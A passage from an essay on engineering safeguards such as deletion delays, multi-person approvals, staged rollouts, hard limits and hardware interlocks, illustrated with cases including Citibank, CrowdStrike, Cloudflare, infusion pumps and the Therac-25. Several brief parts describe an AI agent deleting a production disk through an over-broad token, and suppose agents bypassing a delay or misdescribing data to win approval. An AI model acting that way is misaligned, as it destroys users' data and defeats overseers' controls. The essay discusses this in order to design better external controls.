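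A week after the PocketOS case, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the company had extended the delay to deletions through the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Keeping a volume for two extra days uses only about half a percent of the storage it would use in a year.

A delay of length *D* prevents the loss only if

time to notice + time to cancel < *D*.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of finding the damage, so almost any delay would have been long enough. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopened. For an archive that nobody opens at weekends, such a delay helps only if somebody reads the email in step 3 before the window closes.

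A later thread on Railway's help forum points to a remaining weakness. In May 2026 a customer accidentally replaced a database volume. According to a reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the 48-hour window covers deleted volumes but apparently not wiped ones. Wiping a disk does the same harm as deleting it, so a delay that applies only to deletion still allows data to be lost immediately.

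The other weakness is that the API's message reported a volume as deleted without mentioning the 48-hour delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept seeing the volume in the list and ran the delete command five times. A person in that position eventually asks on a forum, but an AI agent might look for another way to remove the volume, and might find one if its token has broad enough permissions. The delay therefore works better if the controller is told about it.

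### Three approvals for one wrong payment

A delay works well for disk deletion because Railway still holds the data during the delay. Once a bank has sent money to somebody else, it has to ask for it back, so banks rely more on approval before sending a payment.

In August 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, responsible for passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, enough to pay off the loan (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

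Three people had approved the transfer under the bank's "six-eye" procedure. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, a law firm's summary, explains that a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver reviews it a final time. The easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as a full repayment of the loan and divert the principal to an internal account. According to Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, the bank's software sent any payment outside the bank unless someone overrode that default.

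The trial court found that keeping the principal in the bank required three settings and that the maker had used only one. The checker and the approver both believed that one was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the interest was supposed to leave.

Some lenders returned the money. Others kept more than $500 million, and a trial judge ruled in February 2021 that they could, because Revlon owed it to them. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reported that the loan was not yet due and that the judges found the payment strange enough that the lenders should have suspected a mistake. Three people had approved the transfer on the day it was sent. Citibank settled with the last of the lenders in December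 2022, 28 months later.

### The $81 trillion credit

The same banking group made a much larger error in April 2024, with almost no consequences. Four payments totalling $280 for a customer's account in Brazil had got stuck after a sanctions check. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) reports that the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The screen's amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee left them in, a second official who checked the transaction missed them, and Citigroup credited the customer with $81 trillion.

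A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left Citigroup. The bank told Lake that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the funds. That is plausible, since the sum was about 540 times the bank's market value, but the incident did not test those controls.

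The second official looked at the same transaction as the first, while the third employee looked at the balances, where an extra $81 trillion was hard to miss. A simple cap would have been better than either check. If the back-up screen had refused any entry above $1 billion, it would have blocked this one, which was 81,000 times that limit, without anyone having to notice the error.

Errors on that scale have happened more than once. Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report cited by Gandel and Franklin. Several former regulators considered that many unusual, but banks do not have to report near misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether other banks have fewer.

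### Why a second reader of the same screen is not independent

Suppose that each reader overlooks 10% of the errors that a screen makes visible. If two readers miss errors independently of each other, they both miss only 1%. But suppose that 20% of errors do not show on the screen at all, as when everybody misunderstands what a setting does. The share of errors that gets past both readers is then

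0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 20.8%.

A third reader lowers this to 20.1%, but adding more readers cannot lower it below 20%, because all of them miss the invisible errors. These errors limit the benefit of extra readers just as common-cause failures limit the benefit of a second interlock channel. In practice the readers' other mistakes are linked as well, because a reader who knows that a colleague has already approved something tends to check it less carefully.

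The second approver needs a source of information other than the first entry. An approver who retyped the amount from the customer's original instruction, without seeing the first entry, would have typed $280, and the software could have refused the mismatch. Retyping would not have helped with Revlon, because both people would have chosen the same wrong settings. The Revlon approver needed to see the total those settings would send out of the bank, about $900 million, next to the $7.8 million that was due.

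Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an AI agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or a text message to the owner. An agent can type the name, so only the text message brings in a second party. That message should come from the hosting company and state that the volume holds live customer data. If the agent wrote the message, it might mistakenly describe the volume as part of the test copy, and the owner would approve the deletion based on that mistake.

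### What a study of nurses found

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and the evidence for them is thin. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's records to identify errors.

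Hospital policy required a second nurse for 3,563 of the doses:

| How the nurses checked the dose | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| After the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second ("primed") | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Among these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), but the true effect could be anything from a useful 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase. The result is weak evidence against primed checks and almost no evidence about independent ones, since the nurses did only 36 of them.

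For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. Errors were less likely when they did (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). The nurses may have checked more attentively because they had chosen to. More careful nurses may also have asked for more checks, in which case the check itself might have done little to prevent errors. The study was observational, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

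Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital could probably benefit more from spending that time on independent checks of its few most dangerous drugs than on primed checks of thousands of ordinary doses, although the study did not compare these policies.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike update

Approval and testing happen before a change takes effect, so neither can catch a fault that appears only on customers' machines. Staged release limits how many machines receive a bad change, though some still will.

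CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, it sent its customers a new configuration file with rules for detecting attacks. The file made the software try to read a 21st input value from a list of only 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, including computers at airlines and hospitals.

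CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of those already affected crashed again at every restart before they could download a correction. Technicians had to repair a large number of them by hand.

The company already let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but it sent the configuration files to everyone at once because they carried defences against new attacks and speed mattered. In its analysis the following month, the company described the missing check on the number of inputs and promised to release these files in stages too.

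If *N* machines would fail and the first stage reaches a share *f* of them, the damage is at most

*f* × *N*,

as long as somebody notices the fault and stops the release before the second stage. With a first stage of 1%, about 85,000 machines would have crashed, and with 0.1%, about 8,500. A few hours between stages would have been ample for this fault, because the machines crashed almost as soon as they read the file. A fault that slowly fills a disk over two weeks would pass through a release that takes two days.

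The first stage can also be too small to reveal a rare fault. If a fault crashes a share *q* of machines, the chance that at least one of *n* machines crashes is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A first group of 1,000 is practically certain to reveal a fault that crashes one machine in 100 but has only a 10% chance of revealing one that crashes one in 10,000. A fault that is missed because it is rare also does less damage overall, but a more damaging fault can be missed if it is concentrated in machines that the first group leaves out. If the group contains only office laptops, for example, they may all run normally even though the same update would crash every check-in desk at an airport.

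### Cloudflare's size limit

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. On November 18, 2025, many of those sites went offline, partly because of one of Cloudflare's own hard limits.

The bot filter reads a file of "features", the characteristics it uses to tell people from automated programs. Cloudflare regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so the filter could keep up with new bots. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it had reserved memory for 200. The new file exceeded that limit.

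The limit was reasonable, since a program that accepts files of any size can run out of memory. But the software had no instructions for handling a file that was too large, so it crashed, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites got error pages. In the terms used for the morphine pump, the limit stopped the system when it should have refused the file. If the software had kept using the previous file, the websites would have stayed up with a bot filter a few minutes out of date.

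The failures came and went for a while because only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce a good file or a bad one. This pattern led engineers to suspect an attack at first. They stopped distributing new files, restored an old one, and had most traffic flowing again about three hours after the failures began. Sending each file to a few machines first would have limited the damage, but a five-minute cycle leaves little time to judge the results, so rejecting bad files mattered more here than staging.

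On December 5 a second outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers had been rolling out a change gradually. When it caused trouble with an internal testing tool, they switched the tool off through a different system. That system sent the setting to the whole network within seconds, which triggered an old bug.

Cloudflare responded later that month with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". It requires configuration changes to go out in stages, with automatic checks and reversal, as new software already did. Engineers must also review the points where one program reads another's output and choose a sensible response to bad input, such as using the last good file. The company aimed to cover all its production systems by the end of March 2026.

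On February 20, 2026, an automatic clean-up task at Cloudflare was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked the company to stop announcing. Because of a mistake in its query, the task selected every customer-owned block and withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers stopped it. The affected customers became unreachable, some for hours. Cloudflare then said it would add a circuit breaker for withdrawals that are too fast or too broad. Staging the release of the task's code would have helped only if the first stage had limited how many addresses the task could touch, because a single running copy could do all the damage.

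### Closed lists and Utah's prescription pilot

A blocklist names forbidden actions and permits all others, so it misses every harm that its author did not think of. A closed list permits only the actions it names. If Railway had limited Crane's domain token to "add a domain" and "remove a domain", the agent could not have used it to delete a disk, even though nobody at PocketOS had foreseen that it would try.

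In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, without a doctor deciding on each one. The system can renew only the drugs on a closed list of about 190 common ones. The list excludes injections, as well as painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder, many of which people misuse or resell. Because the pilot covers only renewals, a doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient at least once.

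These restrictions hold however badly the AI judges a patient. If somebody persuades it that they need an opioid, it still can't prescribe one, because opioids aren't on the list. This is true only if the software that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy enforces the list. Instructing the AI model to follow it isn't enough.

The list does not help when a permitted drug has become wrong for the patient. A blood pressure tablet that was right last year can be dangerous for someone who has since become pregnant or whose kidneys have begun to fail. The pilot relies on doctors to catch these errors. They review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can handle that class alone, which combines a second approval with staged release.

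If the doctors found no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, another 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing in the first 250. The review can therefore catch a system that is badly wrong about a class of drugs, but some checking has to continue afterwards because the review can't establish that the system is safe enough to leave alone. If the doctors see the AI's decision before they reach their own, their review is only a primed check, like most of those that Westbrook and colleagues observed.

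### When the delay holds back the correction

A delay that applies to every change also delays repairs. Compound, a lending service that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, had this problem in 2021. Its users vote on changes to the program, and every change takes about seven days of review, voting and waiting. The delay is useful because the program controls other people's money, which a malicious change could drain.

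At the end of September 2021, a change that had passed through Compound's whole approval process turned out to contain a bug. The program began to give some users far too many COMP tokens, which Compound pays out as rewards. Nobody had found the bug during the delay before the change took effect, and the delay also applied to the fix. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, explained that nobody could switch off the payments and that any fix would take seven days.

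The program's reward balance also limited the loss. The part that paid out rewards held only about 280,000 tokens, worth roughly $80 million, and could not pay out more than it held. But anyone could refill it from a separate reserve by calling a certain function, and a few days into the wait somebody did. That exposed about 200,000 more tokens, worth over $60 million, to the bug.

Shortening the delay for every change would have helped with the bug but weakened the protection against malicious changes. It would be better to let a small group stop payments immediately, while keeping the full delay for anything that releases money or changes the rules. Compound already had a group that could stop some functions, including new borrowing, but not the rewards. Such a group must only be able to stop things, so that an attacker who took it over could freeze the service but not rob it. A freeze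 can still hurt people who urgently need their money, so it should expire unless users vote to extend it.

Software companies face a similar choice about whether to stage the reversal of a change. In Cloudflare's December outage, the fast system that had spread the bad setting also removed it from the whole network within about a minute once engineers reversed the change. Many operators therefore exempt a return to the previous version from staging, on the grounds that it has already run everywhere without trouble. That is usually sensible, but it failed at Knight Capital, where removing the new code from seven working servers started the old fault on all of them. Trying the reversal on one server first would have taken a minute or two while the firm was losing about $10 million a minute, but that delay would have done less harm than seven more faulty servers. A stop that cut all eight servers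 off from the exchanges would have avoided the choice.

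## Warnings that can be overridden, limits that cannot, and where to set them

A soft limit, like a second approval, works only if someone gives it their attention. It is weaker in one respect, because the warning usually goes to the person who just made the mistake. Hospital pumps and trading systems often have both soft and hard limits, so their records allow a comparison.

### Pump alerts at 90 institutions

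A hospital pump stores its preset limits in its drug library. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. Users who exceeded a hard limit had to reprogram the pump or stop using the library. Changing an infusion's rate by more than a set percentage in one step triggered a warning, which users could override.

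| Type of alert | Alerts | Average share that users overrode | Alerts counted as catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 1,256,976 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change of rate | 2,574,738 | 97.8% | 55,601 |
| Hard limit | 289,650 | none | 289,650 |

Hard limits produced only 7% of the alerts but 68% of the "good catches", the study's name for alerts that led to reprogramming. This definition favours hard limits, since every hard-limit alert counts as a catch because the pump would not run the infusion as entered, while a soft-limit alert counts only if the user changed the settings. The records also don't show whether any of the original entries would have harmed a patient.

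The data cover January 2014 to September 2020 and come from a single pump platform, so current pumps may perform differently. All seven authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. That is more of a concern for the number of catches than for the override rates, which do not make the product look good.

Overriding a warning is often the right decision. A doctor may have ordered an unusually high dose, or a nurse may be raising the rate in steps as a patient's condition changes. *Systemic Defenses to Prevent Intravenous Medication Errors in Hospitals* (Kuitunen, Niittynen and colleagues, 2020), a review of earlier research, reports that 4.8% to 14% of soft alerts led users to avert an error. At the institutions in the Baxter study, users changed the settings after about 6% of soft-limit alerts, or some 80,000 times. Those changes might not have happened without the warnings.

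The same review includes a simulation in which nurses faced doses above a hard limit. They dealt with 75% to 79% of these errors on pumps with a drug library, compared with 38% on conventional pumps, so at least a fifth of the errors still got past the library. The review also cites earlier work that found such pumps unlikely to reduce intravenous medication errors overall. Both findings can be true because many errors, such as giving the right dose to the wrong patient, don't exceed a dose limit.

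Library limits do not apply to infusions that users run outside the library. Souza and colleagues counted 542,051 of these, nearly twice the number of hard-limit alerts. Infusions run outside the library made up 4% of all infusions, but 27% in one institution's data.

### Large overdoses in a neonatal unit

Newborns are especially vulnerable to dosing errors because their doses are tiny and depend on weight. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in one neonatal intensive care unit between 2014 and 2016. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, and the highest doses attempted were 7 to 29 times that maximum. When a dose exceeded only a soft maximum, staff overrode the alert 79% of the time.

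The researchers checked 20 of the 160 blocked attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The hard limits stopped errors such as misplaced decimal points and mix-ups between two drugs that a baby was receiving at the same time. If the 20 were typical, the hard limits stopped about 120 errors in three years, or one in every 3,000 infusion starts. Because the sample was small, the true number could be from about 80 to 145.

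In the other five attempts, nurses may have been trying to fill the tubing quickly before treatment. Filling it took an hour at the normal rate, so nurses entered two to four times the dose to finish in 15 to 30 minutes. A hard limit on the dose blocked them even when no baby would have received the extra drug.

Staff ran 13% of infusions outside the library, partly because it left out many of the fluids the unit used. Leaving them out protected nobody, and adding them would have brought some of those infusions back under the limits without changing the limits themselves.

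### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

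The trader did check the size. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the field the trader checked multiplied the number of units by their price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

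A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a second British regulator, counts 65 hard blocks among them. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click.

One of those soft limits covered the whole basket and triggered at $100 million. But its message was at the bottom of the list and, without price data, could not show the basket's value.

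Two hard blocks together stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. One rejected any order for more than $2 billion of a single stock, and the other rejected any order for more than 200 million shares. A second window then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, $196 billion, and prompted the trader to confirm them. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was about 3,400 times the intended amount.

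| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold shares before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

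The FCA (2024) announced that Citigroup's controls had blocked $255 billion. Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of this, and the trading system rejected seven orders worth the other $7 billion. The system rejected those orders because market data were missing or exchanges were closed for a holiday, so size limits did not block them.

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, below the $2 billion limit. A basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without exceeding the limit for any stock.

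Citigroup had no hard block in London on the basket's total value, though its New York desk had used one since 2013. By 2022, the New York block was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error. It also cut the limit for each stock to $250 million, but 349 orders of that size would still total $87 billion, so the lower limit could not have replaced a limit on the whole basket.

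The damage stayed comparatively small because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Its slow pace worked as a rate limit, although the algorithm was meant for routine execution of large orders.

Even so, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

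The trader, not the staff who monitored trading, found the mistake. One monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it received, and the team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

### How a patient received 38½ tablets

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy was in a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic, and staff gave him 38½. *The Digital Doctor*, a book by the UCSF physician Robert Wachter, made the case well known. Several articles about the book describe how the order passed through the hospital:

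1. A pharmacist asked the doctor to correct an earlier version of the order. The doctor typed 160, meaning 160 mg, or one tablet. The order form was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, as *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* explains.
2. The software warned the doctor that the dose was too high, and the doctor overrode the warning.
3. The order went to the pharmacist, who had to approve every order for a child. The software gave another warning, and the pharmacist let the dose stand.
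4. A robot packed the tablets as a single dose.
5. A nurse thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), the nurse scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the computer confirmed the amount.
6. The boy swallowed all the tablets. He later had a seizure, but recovered.

The order gave the dose in the wrong unit, as 160 mg per kilogram. For a boy of about 38.5 kg, the software correctly calculated 6,160 mg, which is 38½ tablets of 160 mg each.

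Each later check either relied on somebody taking a warning seriously or compared the tablets with the faulty order. The barcode scan could detect the wrong drug or patient but not a wrong order, and it falsely reassured a nurse who had been right to doubt the dose. The robot also replaced people who had handled the tablets. The technology writer Nicholas Carr argues on his blog, Rough Type, that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed so many.

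A cap on the number of tablets in one dose would have stopped this order at any of the last three steps. For example, a robot limited to ten Septra tablets per dose would not have packed it, whatever unit the doctor had chosen. Even patients on high doses normally take far fewer than ten at once.

A less extreme overdose can be fatal. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case report from a medical liability insurer, describes a patient who moved to a rehabilitation centre with the wrong dose of the heart drug digoxin on the medication list. The order was for 625 micrograms instead of 62. The centre's software warned that this exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the doctor about such a discrepancy, but it left the pharmacist free to override the warning without calling, and the pharmacist did so. The patient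 received ten times the intended dose and died.

### Why people stop reading warnings

The doctor at UCSF had learned to expect useless warnings. O'Reilly's page for *The Doctor*, a chapter of Wachter's book, describes them as a constant nuisance. Even an order for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered one. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention alert fatigue.

A small calculation shows why ignoring warnings can seem reasonable. Let *p* be the share of commands that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong commands that trigger a warning and *f* the share of correct commands that also trigger one. Then

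share of warnings that are justified = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong, and warnings appear for every wrong command and 10% of correct ones. Then about 1% of the warnings are justified. A person who overrides every warning without reading it will be right about 99 times in 100 but will let every error through. If only 1% of correct commands trigger a warning, about 9% of the warnings are justified.

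Fewer warnings can therefore stop more errors, even if some errors no longer trigger one. Suppose 100 wrong commands all trigger warnings, but users examine only 10% of warnings because nearly all are false. They stop 10 of the commands. If a higher threshold triggers warnings for only 60 of the 100, but users now examine half of them, they stop 30. The gain depends on how much more often users examine warnings, which a hospital has to measure.

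Warnings also cluster around individual patients. In the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, one patient accounted for 75% of all alerts in one month, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. Such clusters usually came from patients who needed exceptionally high doses, most often at the end of life. A nurse who has just overridden the same alert dozens of times is likely to override it again when the next entry contains a real error.

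About a third of the unit's alerts were for doses below a soft minimum. Staff usually overrode these alerts, which had little potential to prevent harm, so turning some of them off would be an easy improvement. Staff overrode 71% of all alerts in 2014 and 76% in 2016. Growing fatigue or a different mix of patients may explain the increase.

These findings suggest showing fewer warnings and presenting the most serious ones differently. Citigroup's window listed hard and soft blocks together, so a message about a slightly large order looked much like one about a refused order of more than $2 billion. A single line with the basket's total would have been more informative than the 711 warnings. But the confirmation window did show a total, and the trader approved the basket anyway, so better presentation cannot replace a hard limit on the largest errors.

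### Choosing the number

A hard limit should be above any amount that someone legitimately needs and below any amount that does serious harm. For many drugs, including insulin, no such number exists, so hospitals have to decide which errors to allow and which correct doses to block.

Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested their limits before using them on patients. They started with 21 reports of wrong infusion rates from their neonatal unit in Helsinki. Six of the reports involved a misplaced decimal point, and five of those had produced ten times the right rate. They then chose four high-risk drugs and set each upper limit at

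limit = 1.1 × highest usual dose.

The extra 10% leaves room for rounding. Two researchers independently programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, one weighing 1 kg and the other 3.5 kg. They entered 32 usual doses, then the same doses multiplied by 2, 5 and 10. The middle row below gives their results. The other rows apply limits half and twice as high to the same doses:

| Upper limit | Correct doses that exceed it | Twofold errors caught | Fivefold errors caught | Tenfold errors caught |
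|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the proposed limit | 12 of 32 | 22 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Proposed limit | 0 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Twice the proposed limit | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 26 of 32 |

The proposed limit is clearly better than one twice as high, since it catches more errors without obstructing any usual dose. Halving it is harder to justify. Suppose a hospital gives 100,000 infusions and 100 of them have errors, split equally among the three sizes. Suppose also that each of the 32 correct doses is equally common. The proposed limit would catch 73 errors and the halved limit 90, but the halved limit would also obstruct more than 37,000 correct infusions, or about 2,200 for each additional error caught.

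That might be acceptable if every missed error killed a patient and a blocked dose cost ten seconds. In general, tightening a limit is worthwhile if

extra errors caught × harm of each > extra correct actions blocked × cost of each.

Few hospitals can reliably measure both sides of this tradeoff, but in this case the drawbacks increase sharply once the limit drops below the highest usual dose, so it makes sense to set the limit just above that dose.

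As with the insulin pen, patients on low doses get the least protection. The usual dose of dopamine, which raises blood pressure, ranged from 2 to 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with rare doses of up to 15, so the limit was 16.5. A baby who needs 2 could receive more than eight times the right dose without triggering an alert, which is why the limit missed some fivefold errors but no tenfold ones. Separate limits for different groups of patients could better protect those on low doses.

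An upper limit also catches few drug mix-ups. When the researchers entered one drug's rate for another drug, the pumps gave an alert in only 24 of 98 tests, because most of the wrong rates were below the maximum for the drug in the pump. A link that copies each patient's order from the electronic record to the pump could prevent many of these errors, but it would not have helped at UCSF, where the order itself was wrong.

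Staff still have to enter the baby's weight unless the pump receives it automatically. If they enter 3.5 kg for a baby who weighs 1 kg, the limit is 3.5 times too loose, much as a wrong concentration loosened every limit on the morphine pump.

All the limits in the Helsinki test were soft, so when the pump caught an error, it only gave an alert. Staff in the unit that Melton and colleagues studied overrode 79% of alerts for exceeding a soft maximum. If staff in Helsinki did the same with real errors, they would stop only about 7 of the 32 tenfold errors. They would probably do better, since a tenfold dose looks more alarming than a slightly high one, but a hard limit at twice the proposed level would stop 26 without relying on staff.

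Using both limits makes sense, with the soft one just above the usual range and the hard one some distance higher. Melton and colleagues found that many doses above the soft maximum exceeded it by only 20% to 50% and stayed well below the hard maximum. A hard limit at twice the soft one would allow those doses. Only 60% of the drugs and fluids in the library they studied had a hard maximum, so adding missing limits may be more useful than adjusting existing ones.

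The right distance between a normal amount and the limit varies by drug and by industry. Citigroup's new $4 billion limit is 69 times the sale the trader intended, so a tenfold error on that basket would still pass. But the desk's exposure from the client's trade that morning was more than $1 billion, and a $500 million limit on every basket might have blocked legitimate business of that size. Lower limits for each trader or type of order could catch smaller mistakes.

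### Exceptions for emergencies

Intensive care patients occasionally need more than the usual maximum dose, so Kuitunen and colleagues decided against hard limits in their test. If a hard limit blocks an urgent dose, a nurse can run the pump outside the drug library, but that removes every dose limit, including those that would catch a decimal error. A controlled exception is safer because it replaces the limit with a higher one.

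Suppose a pump has a hard limit of 5 micrograms of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, per kilogram per hour, and a dying patient needs 8. A pharmacist could raise the limit to 9 for that patient and that drug for the next 24 hours. If the nurse then typed 80 instead of 8, the pump would still refuse. If the nurse had instead bypassed the pump's drug library, which holds the limits, the pump would deliver ten times the intended dose. The higher limit would also stop the repeated alerts that such patients generate, so a new alert would be more likely to indicate a real problem.

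Someone other than the person or program issuing the command should grant any exception to a hard limit. Otherwise the issuer can still override the limit, only with more steps than a soft limit requires.

A patient in cardiac arrest may not have time to wait for approval, so a hospital can let the bedside team release one fixed extra dose immediately and notify a pharmacist at the same time. The emergency dose has its own cap, and further doses need approval. A trading firm can usually be stricter, because a ten-minute wait for a manager's approval may cost money but doesn't endanger anyone's life.

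Exceptions also need an expiry date. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the error in May 2022. At 15%, the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders. The FCA found that at 5% it would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the old threshold four days after the error.

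On another Citigroup desk, traders changed a maximum order value 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the firm's policy required, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Some of the changes may have been sensible, but making so many suggests that the original limit did not fit the desk's work. The neonatal unit handled that problem in a more orderly way, with a team from several professions that reviewed the pump limits every month and updated the library four or five times a year.

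## Limits that exist only in software, compared with limits in hardware

Traders at Citigroup could change one order limit 985 times because it was a number in a program. A software limit can also contain a programming error and may run on the same computer as the controller it restricts. The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves two radiotherapy machines with the same software fault, only one of which had hardware interlocks against the fault's effects.

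### The same fault in two radiotherapy machines

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, which produced X-rays, and a filter absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. In the worst case, the high-current beam would reach the patient with no target or filter in the way.

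The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such mismatches. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that the Therac-20's computer only added convenience to a machine that could run without one. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and left many of the checks to software alone. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients are known to have received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987.

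The fault that investigators understood best injured two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen.
2. The software read the X-ray settings and began to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, changed the "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds.
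4. One part of the software registered the change and put the turntable in the electron position. The part that controlled the beam looked for changes only at the start of the eight seconds, so it kept the X-ray settings.
5. Nothing compared the two, and the screen showed that the beam was ready.

On March 21, 1986, a patient who should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The screen showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The same fault injured a second patient three weeks later, and both men later died.

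After hearing about the Therac-25 software fault, the physicist Frank Borger at the University of Chicago investigated the Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. Its fuses blew and its breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started, then gave no trouble for months. Borger found that certain ways of editing the screen blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the same fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

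This comparison was not a true experiment, because the two machines also used different accelerators and nobody counted how often the fault occurred on each. But it is clear that the same kind of editing set off the same error on both machines, and that on one of them a circuit outside the software blocked the beam.

The interlocks also hid the fault, which nobody recognized in the Therac-20 until after the accidents with the Therac-25. AECL had meanwhile reused some Therac-20 routines in the new machine, apparently without its quality manager knowing. The routines had a good safety record, but only with the interlocks in place, so the record was weak evidence of how they would perform without interlocks. Investigating the blown fuses might have revealed the fault years earlier.

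### A second fault and the single-pulse shutdown

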